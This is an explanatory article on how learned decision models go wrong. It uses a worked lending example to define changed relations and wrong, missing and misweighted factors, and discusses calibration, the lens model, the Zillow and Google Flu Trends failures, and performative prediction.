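# Sources of error in machine-learning decision systems: changed relations, wrong factors, missing factors and wrong weights

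## How a learned model turns factors into a decision

A learned decision model is a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases and an organisation uses to decide new ones. Lenders use such models to grant or refuse credit, hospitals use them to select patients for extra care, and courts use them to assess the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The formula takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction, which a person or a program then acts on. The decisions can go wrong because the relation between the facts and the outcome has changed, or because the formula uses the wrong facts, leaves out facts that matter or gives facts the wrong weights.

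A factor (also called a feature or variable) is a piece of information the model takes as input. The target is the recorded quantity the model has to predict. For a loan, the factors might be the applicant's debt and savings, and the target might be the amount of money the lender loses.

The word "recorded" matters in that definition because an organisation often has no record of the thing it cares about and has to use a recorded quantity, called a proxy, in its place. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of health systems that predict a patient's future costs as a proxy for the patient's health, because billing records already contain costs. Factors can be proxies too. A lender with no measure of how steady someone's income is may use their years in their current job.

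### Fitting a formula to past cases

Applicants with a given debt and given savings have some average loss. The equation is the actual relation between factor values and average outcome, and the model is an attempt to copy it. Nobody can look up the equation, so the lender has to work from records of old loans, each with its factor values and outcome. Fitting the model means searching for the formula that comes closest to those outcomes.

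Finding the "closest" formula requires a measure of closeness. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the standard method, which is to choose a penalty for each possible mismatch between prediction and outcome, average it over the past cases, and pick the formula with the lowest average. The penalty is called a loss function, but "loss" here doesn't mean the money a lender loses. For numeric targets, a common choice is the squared difference, whose average is the mean squared error. Squaring makes one large miss count more than several small ones that add up to the same size. If three loans with identical factor values lost 1, 2 and 9, the single prediction with the smallest mean squared error is their average, 4. Minimising squared error therefore steers the formula towards the average outcomes that make up the equation.

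In this invented example, we know the lender's equation exactly. The target Y is the loss on a loan, measured in hundreds of dollars above or below the average loss, so Y = 5 means the lender lost $500 more than average. The two factors, debt D and savings S, are both on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance from the mean. An applicant with D = 1 therefore has debts one standard deviation above average.

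Debt and savings have a correlation of −0.5. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together along a straight line, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both always rise together). Here, applicants whose debt is one standard deviation above average have savings about half a standard deviation below average. A proxy works only if the recorded quantity is correlated with the unrecorded one it stands in for.

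The truth about losses is

$$Y = 3D - 2S + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 4 and is independent of both factors. It is luck, by stipulation: no further fact about the applicant would help to predict it. Someone with D = 1 and S = −1 has an expected loss of 3 + 2 = 5. With the same debt and savings of S = 1, the figure drops to 1.

Suppose the lender fits a formula of the form aD + bS. Its mean squared error over all possible loans is

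$$4 + u^2 + v^2 - uv, \qquad u = 3 - a, \quad v = -2 - b.$$

Here u and v are the differences between the two fitted numbers and the true ones, and the last term comes from the correlation. A formula with a = b = 0, which predicts an average loss for everyone, has u = 3 and v = −2, so its error is 4 + 9 + 4 + 6 = 23. The part that depends on u and v is never negative, and is zero only when both are zero.

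Fitting can find that point without anyone knowing the equation. At the minimum, the leftover errors must have no correlation with either factor, since otherwise a small change in a or b would remove some of them. Over a very large pile of loans the average of D × Y is 4 and the average of S × Y is −3.5, which turns the condition into two lines of school algebra:

$$a - 0.5b = 4, \qquad -0.5a + b = -3.5.$$

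The solution is a = 3, b = −2, which gives a mean squared error of 4. This is the irreducible error, the error left when every relevant factor is known and correctly weighted. Its square root is 2, so even the correct model typically mispredicts the loss on a loan by about $200. With real loans, the lender doesn't know the irreducible error, and a large error may come from chance or from a fault in the model.

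### Testing on held-out cases

A real lender has a limited number of past loans, so the fitted values of a and b will slightly reflect chance variation in those loans. The error on the loans used for fitting therefore understates the error on new loans. With only 20 past loans, and a constant to fit as well as a and b, the mean squared error on those loans averages 3.4, lower than the correct model's average of 4. On new loans, the same fitted formulas average about 4.7 (assuming that debt, savings and noise are all normally distributed). With 2,000 past loans, both figures are within 0.01 of 4.

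The remedy is a held-out test, which means setting some past cases aside before fitting, predicting them afterwards, and comparing the predictions with the actual outcomes. Hardt and Recht call the difference between the error on new cases and the error on the fitting cases the generalization gap. The held-out error itself has to be small as well as the gap because, as they point out, a formula that always returns zero has almost no gap and is almost always useless.

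A good result on a held-out test is weak evidence that a model will do well in a different population. If the lender shuffles one pile of loans and splits it in two, both halves come from the same pool of applicants, the same branches and the same years. This fits the usual theory's assumption that old and new cases are independent draws from a single unchanging source. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) distinguish internal validation, which uses data from the same population, from external validation, which uses data on people from a different place, period or setting.

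### What a weight is

In the lender's formula, the weight of debt is 3, so raising D by one unit while holding S fixed raises the prediction by 3. The increase is the same for every applicant, whatever their starting values of D and S, so we can read a linear model's weights directly from its formula.

Most models in use have no single weight per factor in this sense. Even logistic regression lacks one, because it passes a linear formula through an S-shaped curve to give a probability. If one more unit of debt adds 1 on the linear scale, it raises one applicant's probability of default from 50% to 73%, but another's from 95% to only 98%. A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions ending in a fixed number, may have no coefficients at all. A neural network passes the factors through layers of sums and nonlinear functions, with anywhere from dozens to billions of internal coefficients.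 Engineers call these coefficients "weights", although none of them need correspond to the influence of any one factor.

For all these models, a factor's local effect is how far the prediction moves when the model is run again with that factor changed by a set step and the others held fixed. Löwe (2023) applies this method to neural networks, boosted trees and random forests (the last two combine many trees) in *fmeffects*, a software package for the purpose. In a linear model, the local effect of a one-unit step is the factor's coefficient. In other models, it can differ from case to case. When it does, "the weight of debt" means its weight for a particular applicant.

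Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argue for measuring a factor's effect by how much the prediction changes over a finite step, rather than by the derivative, which is the slope at a single point. For example, if a decision tree splits only on whether debt exceeds 1, its prediction is flat on either side of 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at 1, which would suggest that debt is irrelevant. A step from 0.7 to 1.2 crosses the threshold and shows the jump in the prediction.

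They also warn against averaging local effects into one number, because effects in opposite directions can cancel. On a U-shaped curve such as the square of x, a step from −1 to 0 lowers the prediction by 1 and a step from 0 to 1 raises it by 1. The average is zero, even though the factor affects the prediction in both places. A step can also end outside the range of the data. In one of their demonstrations, a random forest fitted to values between −5 and 5 gives irregular effects once a one-unit step ends beyond 5.

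A weight in any of these senses describes the model's predictions. A good fit to past loans does not establish the causal claim that an applicant who paid off some debt would cost the lender less.

### From prediction to action

A prediction of 5 does not yet refuse anyone a loan. For that the lender needs a cut-off, a value t such that predictions above t lead to one action and the rest to another:

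$$\text{refuse if } 3D - 2S > t.$$

Liu and colleagues describe this threshold rule as a widespread way to turn predictions into decisions, with the cut-off set by a budget or by how serious each of the two possible mistakes is relative to the other. They add that human judgment often plays a part too.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lender refuses applicants with predictions above 4. An applicant with D = 1 and S = −1 has a prediction of 5 and is refused, while one with D = 1 and average savings has a prediction of 3 and gets the loan. If debt and savings follow the bell curve, the lender refuses about 18% of applicants.

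A prediction error changes the decision only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the model predicts 9 when the right figure is 6, the applicant is refused either way, because both figures are above the cut-off. A much smaller error, such as predicting 4.1 instead of 3.9, reverses the decision because the cut-off lies between the two. Mean squared error doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it is only a rough guide to how many decisions a faulty model will change.

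### A wrong prediction and a wrong model

If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the loan to the applicant with a prediction of 5 would have had about a 31% chance of coming in below the cut-off of 4. About 31% of such refusals would therefore look mistaken to anyone who could see how the loans would have gone, even though the model is exactly right.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, make the same point about patients. Two people with identical factor values in the best possible model can still have different outcomes, and this doesn't make the prediction wrong. A predicted risk describes the group of people who share those values. If the model uses other factors, the same person belongs to a different group, with a different risk. Barreñada and colleagues call uncertainty due to chance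 aleatoric, and uncertainty due to ignorance of the best model epistemic.

The second part can be large even when a model performs well overall. Barreñada and colleagues fitted 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, varying the training sample, the modelling method, how the factors were measured and which hospital supplied the data, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. With training sets of 10,000 synthetic records built from real ones, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When only the training sample varied, the span was 0.04. Yet on average, the models distinguished malignant from benign tumours across the whole group about equally well in both comparisons.

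Averaging over many cases helps distinguish a model's error from bad luck, because luck averages out. If 100 borrowers all have a prediction of 3 and their individual losses have a standard deviation of 2, the average of their losses has a standard deviation of only 0.2. If that average is 4, chance is a poor explanation, and the model is probably wrong about this group.

### Calibration

Comparing predictions with group averages in this way checks calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. When a calibrated model predicts a 20% risk of default, about 20 in 100 such borrowers default. For a numeric target such as the lender's loss, the average outcome among cases with the same prediction should equal that prediction. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) calls this auto-calibration and treats it as a minimal requirement in insurance pricing, because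 it makes each group of customers who pay the same price cover its own costs on average.

Analysts usually check calibration with a plot. As Van Calster and colleagues describe it, the analyst sorts cases by predicted probability, splits them into five or ten groups of equal size, and plots the observed rate in each group against the average prediction. Points on the diagonal mean that the two agree. Calibration matters for decisions because a cut-off is a fixed number. If every predicted probability were divided by 100, the ranking of cases would not change, but hardly any would still be above the cut-off.

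A well-calibrated model can still be wrong about individuals. The formula that predicts the average loss for every applicant is perfectly calibrated, because the actual losses average out to that prediction, but its mean squared error is 23. Or suppose 100 borrowers have a predicted default risk of 20%, but 50 of them really have a risk of 10% and the other 50 a risk of 30%. About 5 of the first group and 15 of the second will default, which matches the predicted total of 20 even though the predicted risk is wrong for every borrower. Strong calibration requires predictions to be right for each combination of factor values, which Van Calster and colleagues consider practically unachievable. The nearest workable check is to draw separate calibration plots for subgroups, including subgroups defined by facts that the model does not use.

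## The four kinds of error defined

When predictions are wrong for whole groups of borrowers, luck is a poor explanation, and the fault lies in the model or its use. To define the possible faults, we need two populations: the training population, from which the lender took its records, and the deployment population, on which it uses the model. Let X be the factors the model uses and f its prediction. The average outcome for given values of X is m_p in the training population and m_q in the deployment population.

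The equation has changed if cases with the same values of X have a different average outcome in deployment than in training, so that m_q differs from m_p. For example, it has changed if old loans to borrowers with D = 1 and S = −1 lost 5 on average and new loans to such borrowers lose 7, provided there are enough loans to rule out chance. A rise in the average loss over all loans is not enough to show a change in the equation, because the lender may have attracted applicants with more debt.

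A factor is wrong if the model's predictions depend on it even though it has no stable relation to the outcome or the decision-maker is not allowed to use it. Predictions depend on a factor if changing it while holding the others fixed changes at least one prediction. A factor that the model ignores does no harm, so it does not count as wrong. The relation is stable if the factor adds information about the outcome in both populations, and in the same direction. Use is not allowed if a law or binding rule forbids it.

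A factor is missing if the model does not receive it and, among deployment cases with the same inputs X, the average outcome differs with the factor's value. An applicant's income might be strongly correlated with losses and still not be a missing factor, if the debt and savings figures the model receives already provide all the information about losses that income could add.

A factor is misweighted if it is relevant, permitted and available to the model, but the prediction responds to it differently from the way the average outcome did in the training population. The test is whether refitting all the weights together, on ample cases from that population, changes this factor's weight and reduces the error. Refitting one weight at a time can make a correctly weighted factor look misweighted. If the lender's formula were 3D − S, only the weight of savings would be wrong, but raising the weight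 of debt from 3 to 3.5 would cut the mean squared error from 5 to 4.75, because the two factors are correlated.

### Splitting the total error

The four kinds contribute to one total, the model's mean squared error in deployment. Take all deployment cases with the same X. The model makes a single prediction for them, while their outcomes scatter around m_q. The average squared distance from the prediction is therefore the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance between m_q and f:

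$$E(Y-f)^2 = E\,\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X) + E(m_q - f)^2.$$

Some of the scatter is luck and some comes from differences the model cannot see. Let F stand for all the relevant factors, recorded or not. The law of total variance splits the scatter into the average variance among cases that share the same F and the variance of the averages between such groups. Putting this into the equation gives

$$E(Y-f)^2 = E\,\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid F) + E\,\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid F] \mid X\big) + E(m_q - f)^2.$$

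The terms are the irreducible error, the error due to missing factors, and all remaining error. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) use the same law to work out how an unobserved variable adds to the variance of the outcome at a given X. The equation above extends their result by averaging over all deployment cases and adding the distance between the prediction and the average outcome.

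It assumes that X contains no information about Y beyond what F contains. This is plausible when X is a blurred copy of F, as in Gruber and colleagues' example of a low-resolution photograph of a scene. The assumption fails if the record itself affects the outcome. For example, bank staff might chase borrowers whose recorded debt is high, even when the record is wrong. The recorded figure then affects the loss separately from the true debt, so F must include it as a separate factor.

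The last term mixes two faults, which we can separate by going through m_p:

$$m_q - f = (m_q - m_p) + (m_p - f).$$

The difference m_q − m_p is the change in the equation, and m_p − f is the misfit, the model's distance from the equation that held in training. Squaring the sum produces a cross term:

$$E(m_q-f)^2 = E(m_q-m_p)^2 + E(m_p-f)^2 + 2E\big[(m_q-m_p)(m_p-f)\big].$$

Suppose the lender stops collecting data on savings and deletes the savings term from the formula, leaving f = 3D. High debt tends to go with low savings, so the average loss among training cases with debt D is 4D, and the misfit is D. Now suppose the contribution of debt to losses changes in deployment, while the mix of applicants and the contribution of savings stay the same.

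| Contribution of debt in deployment | Irreducible | Missing savings | Change | Misfit | Cross term | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3D, as in training | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 5D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 7 |

When debt comes to matter more, the change and the misfit push in the same direction and the cross term adds 4. When it comes to matter less, they cancel, and a faulty model becomes more accurate because the true relation is now closer to the one the model assumes. How much of the error the change caused therefore depends on the model in use when the change came.

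The equation has no separate term for wrong factors, because they can add to different terms or to none. Suppose the lender includes the last digit of the application number, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and a small training sample happens to give it a weight of 0.5. The prediction then depends on this digit but the average outcome doesn't, which adds 0.25 to the misfit. A shortcut adds to the change instead, since m_p varies with it and m_q does not. A forbidden factor that predicts equally well in both populations adds nothing to the error.

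A shortcut therefore meets the tests for both a changed equation and a wrong factor. To check whether anything else has changed, one can delete the factor from X and compare the populations again. If the average outcomes given the remaining factors now agree, the shortcut was the only problem. If they still differ, the equation has also changed in some other way.

The misfit also includes errors other than wrong weights. A model that predicts every loss $100 too high has a misfit of 1 even if every weight is correct.

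### Hard cases

In this decomposition, a factor is relevant if it predicts the outcome, even if it does not cause the outcome or the law bars the decision-maker from considering it. For example, years in the current job is a relevant factor for a lender if average losses differ between borrowers with more and fewer years, even if staying in a job does nothing to prevent losses.

Whether a factor causes the outcome affects whether it will stay relevant. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that models built for prediction are sensitive to changes and reactions, and unreliable as a guide to the underlying system. If applicants learn that the lender counts years in a job, some will put off leaving a job until the loan comes through, and years in a job will become a less reliable sign of steady income. Knowing why a factor predicts the outcome gives the lender some reason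 to expect it to keep doing so, but many useful factors are not causes.

Lawfulness is separate from accuracy. If nationality helps to predict losses even among applicants with the same debt and savings, but the law forbids lenders to use it, then a model that uses nationality has a wrong factor. A model that omits it has a missing factor by the test above, and therefore a higher mean squared error. Both classifications are correct. The decomposition measures how much accuracy is lost by obeying the law, but it does not determine whether the lender should accept that loss.

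The debt-only formula raises a similar problem about weights. With savings left out, 4D is the best predictor, with an error of 7, against 8 for 3D. But 3 is the contribution of debt when savings stay fixed. If the invented equation is also causal, 3 is the weight to use to predict what would happen if someone paid off one unit of an applicant's debt. The four definitions are for models that predict, so by their standard 4 is the right weight here and 3 is a misweight. Anyone who wants to use the model to choose interventions needs to judge its weights by causal effect instead.

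Error from a badly measured factor counts as missing-factor error. Suppose the lender has savings again but records debt with an independent error of variance 1. The best formula now gives recorded debt a weight of about 1.3 instead of 3, and savings a weight of about −2.9 instead of −2. Gruber and colleagues describe how a model partly attributes the influence of a badly measured feature to related features with less measurement error. The new weights are the right ones for the recorded data, so there is no weight error. But borrowers with identical records can still differ in true debt, which the model lacks, so the missing-factor term rises from 0 to about 3.9. Gruber and colleagues treat a wholly missing variable as the limiting case, in which the measurement error is so large that the record is useless.

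A change in the mix of cases can also be mistaken for a change in the relation between the factors and the outcome. Carnegie Mellon lecture notes on failures in data mining define covariate shift as a change in how common the factor values are while their relation to the outcome stays the same. This is harmless if the model has the relation exactly right, but a straight line fitted to a curve is only a local approximation. Suppose the average outcome is the square of x and the training cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line has a slope of 1. For cases spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best slope is 3, although the curve has not changed. At x = 2 the old line predicts about 1.8, but the correct figure is 4. In the decomposition, m_q still equals m_p, so all of this error is misfit. The misfit grows because the average is now taken over cases that the line never fitted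 well.

### Earlier classifications

Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, have long used the term "specification error" for cases where a model's form or choice of variables misrepresents the process behind the data. The usual causes are a formula of the wrong shape, an omitted variable, an irrelevant variable, and an outcome that itself influences one of the factors. These clearly overlap with misweighted, missing and wrong factors. Econometricians apply a different standard, however, because they often want the coefficients of the true process. By that standard the weight of 4 in the debt-only formula is biased, even though no other debt-only weight predicts better. The list also leaves out changed equations, because specification error is a mismatch between a model and a single process.

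A closer parallel is the lens model, which psychologists use to study human judgment. A person cannot see tomorrow's weather or a patient's intelligence directly and has to infer it from cues, as if looking through a lens. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fritz Heider. Egon Brunswik developed it for research on perception, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgment in 1955. In Hammond's study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' results on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

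The lens model equation breaks such a correlation into parts. It owes a good deal to peer review: according to the Brunswik Society (2022), the editor of *Psychological Review* sent a manuscript by Hursch, Hammond and Hursch to the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker, whose own paper on the equation appeared in 1964. An analyst fits two linear formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the person's judgments. In the version that Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, write out, with R_s here for the judge's consistency, the equation is

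$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}.$$

Here r_a is achievement, the correlation between judgments and outcomes. R_e is the correlation between the outcome and the formula fitted to it, and measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues. R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the formula fitted to them, and measures how consistently the person applies a linear rule. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, so it is high when the person weighs the cues in roughly the right proportions. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It can be positive if the person makes good use of a curved relation or a cue the analyst left out.

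We can treat the lender's formula 3D as the judge, with debt and savings as the cues. Then R_e is 0.91, G is 0.92 and R_s is 1, because the formula is applied consistently. The term containing C is therefore zero, and achievement is 0.83. If the lender changes the formula to 4D, these numbers stay the same, although the mean squared error falls from 8 to 7. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the lens model equation can be used to detect weights in the wrong proportion but not weights that are all too large or too small by the same factor.

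The split between G and R_e also depends on the analyst's list of cues. If the analyst removes savings from the list, G rises to 1 and R_e falls to 0.83. The same loss of information then looks like a limit of the task rather than a fault of the judge.

Consistency matters far more for people than for formulas. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* says lens model research has shown that inconsistency typically limits human judgment more than systematic bias does. This is why psychologists have tried replacing a judge with a linear formula fitted to the judge's own decisions. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) explain in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that the replacement keeps G and R_e and sets R_s to 1. The formula removes only the judge's inconsistency and keeps the wrong weights.

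The lens model equation has no term for a changed relation, because the analyst estimates one set of weights for the world and one for the judge across all the trials. Scholten and colleagues object that the method therefore cannot show when a person changed how they used the cues. For the same reason, it cannot show when the world changed.

Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, start from failed systems instead of an equation. They borrow the management theorist Russell Ackoff's distinction between errors of omission, which are failures to do something that should have been done, and errors of commission, which are doing something that should not have been done. They apply it to a system's inputs, processing and outputs and identify 28 causes of failure. A missed channel of useful information, which is a missing factor, counts as an omission.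 Irrelevant data columns, which are wrong factors, count as commissions. Obsolete training data, the nearest entry to a changed relation, count as an omission. The paper splits wrong weights between failing to process an important part of the input and focusing on an unimportant part.

Chanda and Banerjee's scheme covers failures that cannot be described as prediction errors. A driverless shuttle in Las Vegas stopped for a reversing lorry but did not sound its horn, and the lorry scraped it. Better predictions might have made the shuttle stop earlier, but Chanda and Banerjee also point out that the designers had made no provision for using the horn.

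Chanda and Banerjee concede that their categories are not strictly separate, and one of their own cases fits both. Amazon built a tool to rate the CVs of software engineers and dropped it after it consistently rated women lower. Chanda and Banerjee classify this as an error of omission, because the training data contained too few women. But they also report that the tool favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on men's CVs. Those verbs are a wrong factor, which makes relying on them an error of commission. The shortage of data on women plausibly explains why the tool favoured the verbs, so the omission may have led to the commission. The four definitions avoid this ambiguity because they describe only the finished model, not how it was produced.

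### Where the boundaries move

Gruber and colleagues raise a more basic objection to dividing up error. They define aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to chance, as the variance of the outcome given the factors in use, and epistemic uncertainty as the rest. Their example is a fair die. With no information about the throw, all the uncertainty about the result is aleatoric, but exact measurements of the die's position and motion would make the result predictable and leave no aleatoric uncertainty. What counts as chance therefore depends on which factors are available.

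In the decomposition, whether an error counts as irreducible or as a missing factor depends on what F includes. A borrower's sudden illness is irreducible error if F includes only what a lender could reasonably record, but a missing factor if F includes the borrower's future medical history.

Whether an error counts as a changed equation or a missing factor also depends on which factors the model includes. Gruber and colleagues discuss survey offices whose experts assign occupation codes to people's short descriptions of their jobs. In a study they cite, experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of codes, while pairs from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. If a model is trained on one institute's codes and used at another, the equation has changed, because the same text now goes with different codes. If the model were instead trained on codes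 from both and given the institute as an input, the relation would be the same at both, and the institute would be the factor that had been missing. In principle, adding enough such factors would eliminate all changes, but Gruber and colleagues admit that this has little practical value, since nobody knows all the factors or could measure them.

For yes-or-no outcomes, chance and ignorance are linked even when F is fixed. In the earlier example, 100 borrowers have a predicted default risk of 20%, but half really have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 30%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability r is r(1 − r), which is 0.16 at 20%. The irreducible part is the average of the two halves' variances, 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. The missing factor accounts for the other 0.01. Adding the factor that reveals each borrower's true risk would also change the amount of chance attributed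 to that borrower, raising it from 0.16 to 0.21 for the riskier half. Gruber and colleagues prove more generally that a model with a missing factor can understate the uncertainty about some cases while overstating it on average.

They add that the two kinds of uncertainty do not sum to the total even in simple linear regression. This objection concerns the width of a prediction interval, which involves a square root. The lender who fitted a formula to 20 loans had an average squared error on new loans of about 4.7, made up of 4 from luck and 0.7 from estimation. The square roots of the two parts, which are the typical misses, are 2 and about 0.84. They sum to about 2.84, but the square root of the total is about 2.17. The decomposition uses only squared errors, which do add up.

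The decomposition is exact once someone has fixed the factors, the model and the two populations, but how it labels the errors depends on those choices. The term E(m_q − f)² does not depend on F, because it involves only the factors in use, the prediction and the deployment population. A lender can therefore estimate how much it would gain by refitting the same factors to new loans without first deciding what counts as luck. Dividing the rest of the error between luck and missing factors is harder. If a newly recorded factor lowers the error on fresh cases, that proves something was missing, but failing to find such a factor after many attempts does not prove that the remaining error is luck.

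## When the relation between factors and outcome changes

Three things can change between when a lender fits its model and when it uses it. The mix of applicants can change while the equation stays the same, which is the covariate shift described above. Defaults can become more or less common while the spread of debts and savings stays the same both among defaulters and among borrowers who repay, which is called label shift. Finally, the equation itself can change, which is also called concept drift.

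If a model was right for every combination of factor values, only a change in the equation can make it wrong. In the decomposition above, such a model has f = m_p, so the misfit is zero and E(m_q − f)² equals E(m_q − m_p)², the change in the equation. Covariate shift changes how often the lender uses each prediction, but not whether it is correct.

A rise in a model's error is weak evidence that the relation between factors and outcome has changed. The error of a correct model can also rise under covariate shift, when the mix of cases changes but the relation stays the same, because some cases are more uncertain than others. If all borrowers have a 10% risk of default and the model predicts 10%, its mean squared error is 0.09. If the lender switches to borrowers with a 30% risk and the model correctly predicts 30%, the error is 0.21.

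Label shift makes a correct model wrong by changing the equation that relates the factors to the outcome. Suppose 60% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers have high debt. When 10% of all borrowers default, 25% of those with high debt do. If the overall default rate rises to 20% and the share with high debt stays the same in each group, 43% of high-debt borrowers default, and a model that still predicts 25% is badly wrong. The overall rate could also double because the lender attracts riskier applicants, each with the risk that the model predicts. In that case the equation is unchanged and the model needs no repair.

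A lender that monitors factors and losses separately can miss a change in the equation that relates them. *Explanation Shift* (2022) constructs a case in which two factors swap weights. For the invented lender, the equivalent is a change from 3D − 2S to 2D − 3S. If debt, savings and noise follow bell curves, the distributions of debt, savings, predictions and losses all stay the same, but the old formula's mean squared error rises from 4 to 5. The lender can detect the change only by comparing individual losses with the corresponding factor values. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for shifts in the factors, in the outcome, and in the outcome given the factors.

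### Two changes with the same error

Suppose the lender uses the correct formula, 3D − 2S, and the true weight of debt then rises from 3 to 5. Each prediction is now off by a further 2D. Since D has a variance of 1, this raises the mean squared error from 4 to 8. The error is also 8 if every loss instead rises by 2 and the weights stay the same, but the two changes are otherwise very different. In the table, a positive miss means that the prediction is too low.

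| | Weight of debt rises from 3 to 5 | Every loss rises by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average miss at D = −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Average miss at D = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average miss at D = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average miss at D = 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average miss over all applicants | 0 | 2 |
| Mean squared error | 8 | 8 |
| Applicants on the wrong side of the cut-off | 8% | 14% |

When every loss rises by 2, the lender will notice quickly, because the average loss over 100 loans rises by many times what chance could explain. When the weight of debt rises, the predictions are too high for low-debt applicants and too low for high-debt applicants, and the errors cancel across all applicants. They would not quite cancel among the loans the lender made, because it refused many of the high-debt applicants. To find the fault, the lender has to plot the errors against debt.

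The last row assumes bell curves and the cut-off of 4 from the earlier example. The lender refuses 18% of applicants in both cases, but should refuse 26% after the change in weight and 32% after the general rise. The change in weight affects fewer decisions because the largest errors it causes are mostly far from the cut-off. For example, an applicant with very low debt is an even better risk than the old formula predicts, but gets the loan either way.

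### Shocks and slow drift

Some changes come from outside and arrive within weeks, such as a recession, a new law or an epidemic. The US property company Zillow closed its home-buying service, Zillow Offers, in one such period. The service bought homes, renovated them and resold them, so it needed to predict each home's resale price. Zillow Group (2021) announced the closure on 2 November 2021, with a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had bought in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce.

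The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". Zillow Group told investors on the call that it had needed to forecast prices three to six months ahead and that its forecasts had been both too high and too low. The market had turned. Zillow seemed to buy most often in the $250,000 to $500,000 range. According to Bank of America figures cited by Fortune (2021), year-on-year growth in the number of these homes sold peaked at 48% in May 2021 and then fell to about 3%.

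All this is consistent with a changed equation but does not prove one. Zillow Group's regulatory filing also lists capacity constraints, a difficult labour market and supply problems among the reasons for closing. If a home waits months for a builder, its price must be forecast further ahead than Zillow did when it bought the home. Selection would also cost a buyer money even if the equation were stable. Owners accept an offer more readily when it is too high, so a buyer whose model is right on average over all homes will overpay for the homes it buys. The filings do not contain enough information to tell these explanations apart.

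Other changes are slow. As wages rise, a debt of $10,000 becomes easier to repay. A formula that uses debt in dollars gradually gives it too much weight, though no single month looks unusual.

Google Flu Trends is a well-known case of a relation that changed partly because the company supplying the data changed its product. It used Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a figure that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes from surveillance reports. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons for the error. The first is "big data hubris", the assumption that a very large dataset can replace conventional data collection, which made it easy to pick search terms with no lasting connection to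 flu (a wrong factor). The second is "algorithm dynamics". Google kept changing its search engine and people kept changing how they searched, so the same number of searches no longer corresponded to the same amount of illness.

Google Flu Trends could have been corrected throughout, because the CDC kept publishing the true figures. Lazer and colleagues argue that with recalibration it "could have largely healed itself", although they add that recalibration is no substitute for continuing evaluation. Google Flu Trends failed to use outcomes that were already available, whereas Zillow learned the outcome of a purchase only months after paying for it.

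### When people respond to the model

Predictions can also change the relation they came from. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. A relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. The legal scholar Frank Fagan illustrates this in *The Un-Modeled World* (2022) with a dam that Wisconsin might build to protect 2,000 families from flooding. Safety might attract another 200 families, and an ugly dam might drive some residents away, so nobody can work out from the old records alone how many families the dam would protect.

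Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the case in which the policy is the model itself. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate for that reason, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Write θ for the model's internal numbers and D(θ) for the population of cases that results when the bank acts on that model. (This D has nothing to do with debt.) A model θ_PS is performatively stable if

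$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where Z is a case with its factors and outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. In words, the bank deploys the model, collects the cases that follow, refits, and gets the same model back.

We can recast the paper's simplest example, a biased coin, as two equally large groups of borrowers, risky (X = 1) and safe (X = −1). The probability of default is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly predictions affect outcomes, and the model predicts ½ + θX. If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, and the bank treats everyone alike, 60% of the risky group default. A model fitted to those records predicts 60%, the bank raises the group's interest rate, and 62% default. Refitting gives a prediction of 62%, after which 62.4% default, and the sequence settles at 62.5%. The model is then stable, and its predictions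 match what happens.

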